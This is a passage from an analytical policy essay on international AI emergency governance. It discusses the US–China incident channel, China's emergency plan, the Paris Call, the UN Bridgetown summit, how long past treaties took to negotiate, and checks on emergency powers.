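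Trump then told reporters that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI. He did not say what they would contain or when the two governments would negotiate them, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). In September he had told the UN that his country "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI (Xinhua, *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly*, 2026). The two positions are compatible because he objects to rules that others would write for American companies, and an arrangement between two leaders leaves him free to change his mind.

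KJZZ also reports that Trump had recently replaced the White House's cyber director after a series of technology outages. Such turnover is a small example of why a contact point should be an office rather than a person. A channel that depends on the rapport between two presidents, or on the treasury secretary's interest in the subject, may end when they leave office.

In two months the governments had agreed that a channel should exist but had said nothing in public about when they would use it. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former American security official, thinks the September results may already be close to the most the relationship allows. Chan considers an arms control treaty for AI very unlikely for the foreseeable future. If they are right, Truby's claim that a procedure is easier to agree on than a treaty or an agency holds for these two countries. But a procedure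 is still harder to agree on than he suggests, because the governments have left its triggers undefined.

The arrangement also excludes other countries. The Jakarta Post points out that Southeast Asian countries are about to build American and Chinese AI into their banks, ports and public services, yet have no part in the arrangement. Two governments could settle an incident privately without telling the countries where it did damage until much later, if at all. A promise to inform any affected third country would be easy to add to the channel.

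### Who decides inside China

China has gone further than most countries in deciding who would be in charge of a domestic AI emergency. Its national emergency plan of February 2025, issued by the Communist Party's central leadership and the State Council, the country's cabinet, covers AI security incidents. China grades most public emergencies at four levels. Local governments handle the less serious ones and the national leadership takes over the most serious, so officials who thought an AI failure had become an emergency would know where to refer the decision.

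Adding AI to the list was easy for China because one authority wrote the plan for officials who have to obey it, and nobody had to reconcile 193 governments' views about which risks mattered most. Other states can add AI to their existing plans with almost no effort, but the Chinese example is little evidence of how quickly independent governments could agree on a common plan.

Listing AI security in a domestic plan also doesn't oblige Chinese officials to tell Tokyo or Washington that something has gone wrong. A clear chain of command may help with the usual worry, that a local official will hide bad news from the capital. But it may also make warnings to foreign counterparts less likely, since nobody below the top would dare to send one without permission. The incident channel would therefore work best if both governments authorised their contact points in advance to send a first, limited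 notice on their own initiative.

### What companies and governments signed in Paris

The Paris Call for AI security is the widest written commitment on AI incidents so far. It came out of a meeting that President Emmanuel Macron held on 9 November 2026. The leaders of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, Japan, Norway, the Netherlands, Britain and Sierra Leone took part, as did Bessent, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, and researchers including Bengio.

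ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) gives the fullest account of the text. The signatories promised to strengthen early warning and the notification of serious incidents, expressly including possible losses of control. They would also study a dedicated mechanism for international cooperation. Developers promised to create ways to interrupt their models and to let qualified outsiders evaluate them. Governments promised to clarify who is liable for large-scale damage, including damage abroad, and planned confidential channels for whistleblowers.

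The call includes several parts of Truby's playbook, and companies signed it as well as states, which no emergency treaty allows. That is an advantage because only OpenAI could have warned Australia. The call also relies on the existing network of AI safety institutes, now renamed, which is consistent with the extension view. But the French government's statement set no timetable or penalties, according to Libnanews (2026). The signatories also set no deadline for notification, so a company that took 30 days to validate its facts could still claim to have kept its promise.

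Macron said in a message reported by dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework* that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed the call by 23 November. He argued that companies should have to accept the principles before selling in a country's market. This requirement would give the call some force without a treaty, especially if the European Union adopted it. It would work less well for the smaller signatories, because a company might stay out of their markets.

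China's leader was not at the meeting. A week later, reporters asked the Chinese foreign ministry about a separate AI declaration that the United States and nine other countries had reportedly signed. Its spokesperson, Mao Ning, said that countries should not draw ideological lines in AI or form closed, exclusive circles, according to the Chinese outlet Jiemian. China says it wants the UN to be the main channel, with its American dialogue alongside (Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026)), while the United States prefers almost any other forum. A common emergency procedure would have to be acceptable to both, so its drafters may have to let states join through different forums, for instance by writing the same contact format into the bilateral channel, the Paris Call and a UN document.

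### What Guterres asked for in Bridgetown

Two weeks after Paris, the UN and Barbados held a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown, where Guterres called for a multilateral framework for managing AI's risks. In one version of his appeal, he asked states to "begin discussions" on the framework. In another, which Mediafax's *Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi* takes from AFP, he asked them to develop it over the next year, with independent and credible oversight. States could easily start talks within a year, but finishing them in that time would be far faster than usual.

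The framework would include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, basic transparency and independent evaluation of advanced models. According to Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit*, Guterres also wanted countries to report serious incidents across borders and be more open about near misses. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, said before the summit that the framework would give countries a structure for building their own safety systems, and would not be a treaty or a regulation.

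Independent oversight fits badly with that description. If each country appoints its own evaluators, the countries with the leading developers will supervise themselves, and other governments will doubt the findings as much as before. If the evaluators answer to an international body, somebody has to found it, pay for it and give it access to company laboratories. Guterres could reasonably leave this vague in a speech meant to start negotiations, but this is where supporters of existing tools and supporters of new institutions would disagree.

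The proposal also did not settle who would declare an emergency. It mostly concerns testing and transparency in ordinary times, so states could adopt all of it and still have no agreed trigger for declaring one. Of its elements, cross-border incident reporting would help most in an emergency, and negotiators could finish it first.

The summit showed why small countries want more than a hotline between two capitals. Citing World Bank figures, Gill said high-income countries have about 500 incident response teams and low-income countries have six (Head Topics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*). A country without a team can receive a warning through its contact point but do little about it. The Bridgetown Call to Action asked governments, companies and foundations to invest in AI capacity in poorer countries, but named no donors for the roughly $3 billion fund Guterres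 has proposed.

Asked whether her government should have an off switch for foreign models in an emergency, Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, said yes, and that it should be a condition of sale. A government can put such a clause into its next contract without anyone's permission. The switch would stop a faulty model running the country's own tax office or hospitals, but not an agent attacking them from abroad. It could also cause a second emergency if the hospitals had no backup.

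Whether the leading powers will take part is uncertain. Berliner Zeitung found no evidence of commitments from Washington or Beijing. The next opportunities are a General Assembly meeting on 15 December 2026 and the second session of the Global Dialogue, in New York in May 2027, by which time Guterres will have left office. *UN urges faster action to protect children from AI harm* (Donmez, 2026) reports that representatives of 170 countries attended the Dialogue's first session, in July 2026, so the forum has the breadth that the Paris meeting lacked. At that session the General Assembly's president, Annalena Baerbock, told governments not to wait until all 193 members had agreed. She was talking about harm to children, but the advice applies equally to contact points, which are useful as soon as two countries have them.

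### How long agreements have taken

If procedures were much easier to agree on than institutions, they should take less time to negotiate. Four earlier negotiations allow a rough check of this.

| Agreement | Starting point | States adopted the text | Time taken | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear early notification convention | Chernobyl accident, April 1986 | September 1986 | 5 months | October 1986 |
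| Founding statute of the IAEA | US proposal, December 1953 | October 1956 | 2 years 10 months | July 1957 |
| Pandemic agreement | Decision to negotiate, December 2021 | May 2025 | 3 years 5 months | Not yet |
| UN cybercrime convention | Decision to negotiate, December 2019 | December 2024 | 5 years | Not yet |

The nuclear convention is the best example for the view that existing tools suffice, but its negotiators benefited from earlier work. In 1985 the IAEA published guidelines on reporting nuclear accidents and exchanging information, which states felt no urgency to make binding. After Chernobyl, negotiators could work from those guidelines in an organisation that already employed the experts they needed. This supports preparing a draft in advance, as Wilkinson and colleagues recommend, at least as strongly as it supports the idea that procedures are easy to agree on.

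In the other three rows, contrary to the expected pattern, states founded a new agency in less time than they needed for either the pandemic agreement or the cybercrime convention, neither of which created an organisation comparable to the IAEA. COVID-19 delayed the cybercrime talks, and governments disagreed about which acts to treat as crimes and how to protect human rights. In the pandemic talks, rich and poor countries argued over who would share virus samples and who would get the resulting vaccines. They left that question to an annex, and nobody could sign the agreement without it. These negotiations were slow because of the amount of money and control at stake.

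Four cases cannot show how long an AI agreement would take. The starting points are not really comparable, since one is an accident, another a speech and the other two formal decisions. Choosing earlier or later starting points would change the figures by months. The IAEA's founders also had far fewer states to satisfy than negotiators do now. The table includes only agreements that states completed, so it omits the 1946 plan for international control of atomic power and Guterres's emergency platform.

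A one-year deadline looks ambitious in light of these cases. Only the nuclear convention took less than a year, and it followed a disaster and started from an existing draft. States could probably agree within a year on a list of contact points and a form for reporting incidents, since neither requires them to give up much. A common severity scale would take longer if a high rating required governments to act. Judging by what happened to the emergency platform, giving one person the power to declare an emergency looks as hard as founding a modest institution, and perhaps harder.

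### Powers that outlast the emergency

Some objections to letting an official declare an AI emergency are reasonable. The official may declare one too readily or keep the emergency powers afterwards, and an international official does not answer to voters.

In *Emergency Powers of International Organizations* (2019), the political scientist Christian Kreuder-Sonnen examined what happens to such powers. He studied how the Security Council after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the WHO during two epidemics, and the European Union during the euro crisis each went beyond their normal authority. States later made some of the new powers permanent and cut others back. He attributes much of the difference to whether the organisation could persuade others, despite its critics, that its powers were proportionate to the danger.

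During the SARS outbreak of 2003, the WHO advised travellers to avoid cities such as Toronto and Beijing and openly criticised China for withholding information, although no rule clearly allowed it to do either. The outbreak ended within months, and most governments thought the WHO had been right. Two years later they revised the International Health Regulations to authorise much of what it had done, including acting on reports from sources other than the government concerned.

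In June 2009 the WHO declared swine flu a pandemic. The disease turned out to be milder than many had feared. Critics accused the organisation of exaggerating, and this time the debate was about how to restrain it. The WHO had also kept the names of its emergency advisers secret until the pandemic was over, which made it hard to answer the charge that some had ties to vaccine manufacturers.

This suggests that the first declared AI emergency would largely determine whether anyone could declare a second. A co-ordinator who wrongly raised the alarm over a leading company's model might lose the role. Advisers' conflicts of interest would also be a bigger problem, because most people who understand the most advanced models work for the companies that build them, used to work there, or depend on them for access. A co-ordinator would need to publish the advisers' names and financial interests when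 declaring the emergency, because publishing them a year later would not persuade anyone that the advice had been impartial.

SARS also shows the risk of restricting the co-ordinator too tightly. The WHO's verification rule exists partly because officials once exceeded their authority in a good cause. A body that could never depart from its mandate might have waited for the Chinese government to report. It is reasonable to want a co-ordinator who can take some initiative, provided that someone else can end the measures.

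J. Benton Heath, an American law professor, treats the WHO's role as a form of emergency power in *Global Emergency Power in the Age of Ebola* (2016), even though the organisation cannot command states. An AI co-ordinator who could only convene and advise would seem to hold similar power. If a UN official named a particular model as the suspected cause of an emergency, banks and hospitals might stop using it within hours and the developer's share price could collapse. No court could undo that a month later, so later review is a weak safeguard for a declaration, even if it works well for an order. It would be better to require written reasons from the start, and to let the co-ordinator declare an emergency without naming a product until the evidence was good.

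The Security Council's experience shows what happens when review is missing. After 2001 it greatly expanded a list of people suspected of links to al-Qaeda. Every state had to freeze their money, and they had no hearing. In 2008 the European Union's highest court struck down the measures that applied the list to Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman. The Council kept the list, but in 2009 it created an ombudsperson to consider requests for removal. A company would need something similar, and much faster, if states blocked its service.

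The camps offer different safeguards. Truby wants emergency powers to be reviewable but does not say who would review them. Wilkinson and colleagues favour preset conditions, which would prevent a minister from inventing an emergency but would leave the minister powerless in one that nobody had described beforehand. The automatic 30-day expiry in the treaty by Scher and colleagues is probably the most dependable safeguard, because it works even if nobody dares to object.

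All of these arrangements would be stronger if whoever declared the emergency did not gain the powers that followed. For example, an AI safety institute could make the finding and a minister could give the orders, with parliament or a court able to end them. The International Health Regulations come close to this, since the WHO Director-General declares the emergency and governments decide what to do. Separating the roles would slow the response slightly, but most of the delay in past emergencies came before anyone had reached a decision, so the extra delay seems acceptable.

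National governments are more likely to abuse an emergency declaration, because they have police. A government could cite an AI emergency as a reason to block social networks before an election or to detain people who had spread a supposedly faked video. Existing law limits such abuse, a point that supporters of the existing-tools view could make more often. Under Article 4 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a state may suspend certain rights only in an officially proclaimed emergency that threatens the life of the nation, and only as far as the situation strictly requires. It may never suspend others, such as the right not to be tortured. It must also immediately tell the other parties to the covenant, through the UN Secretary-General, which rights it has suspended and why.

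That notice could also serve as an early warning, because a government that suspends rights over an AI failure has to tell other countries about the failure. The Covenant binds the United States but not China, which signed it in 1998 and has never ratified it. For the Covenant's limits on suspending rights to apply in both countries, an AI protocol would have to state them itself.
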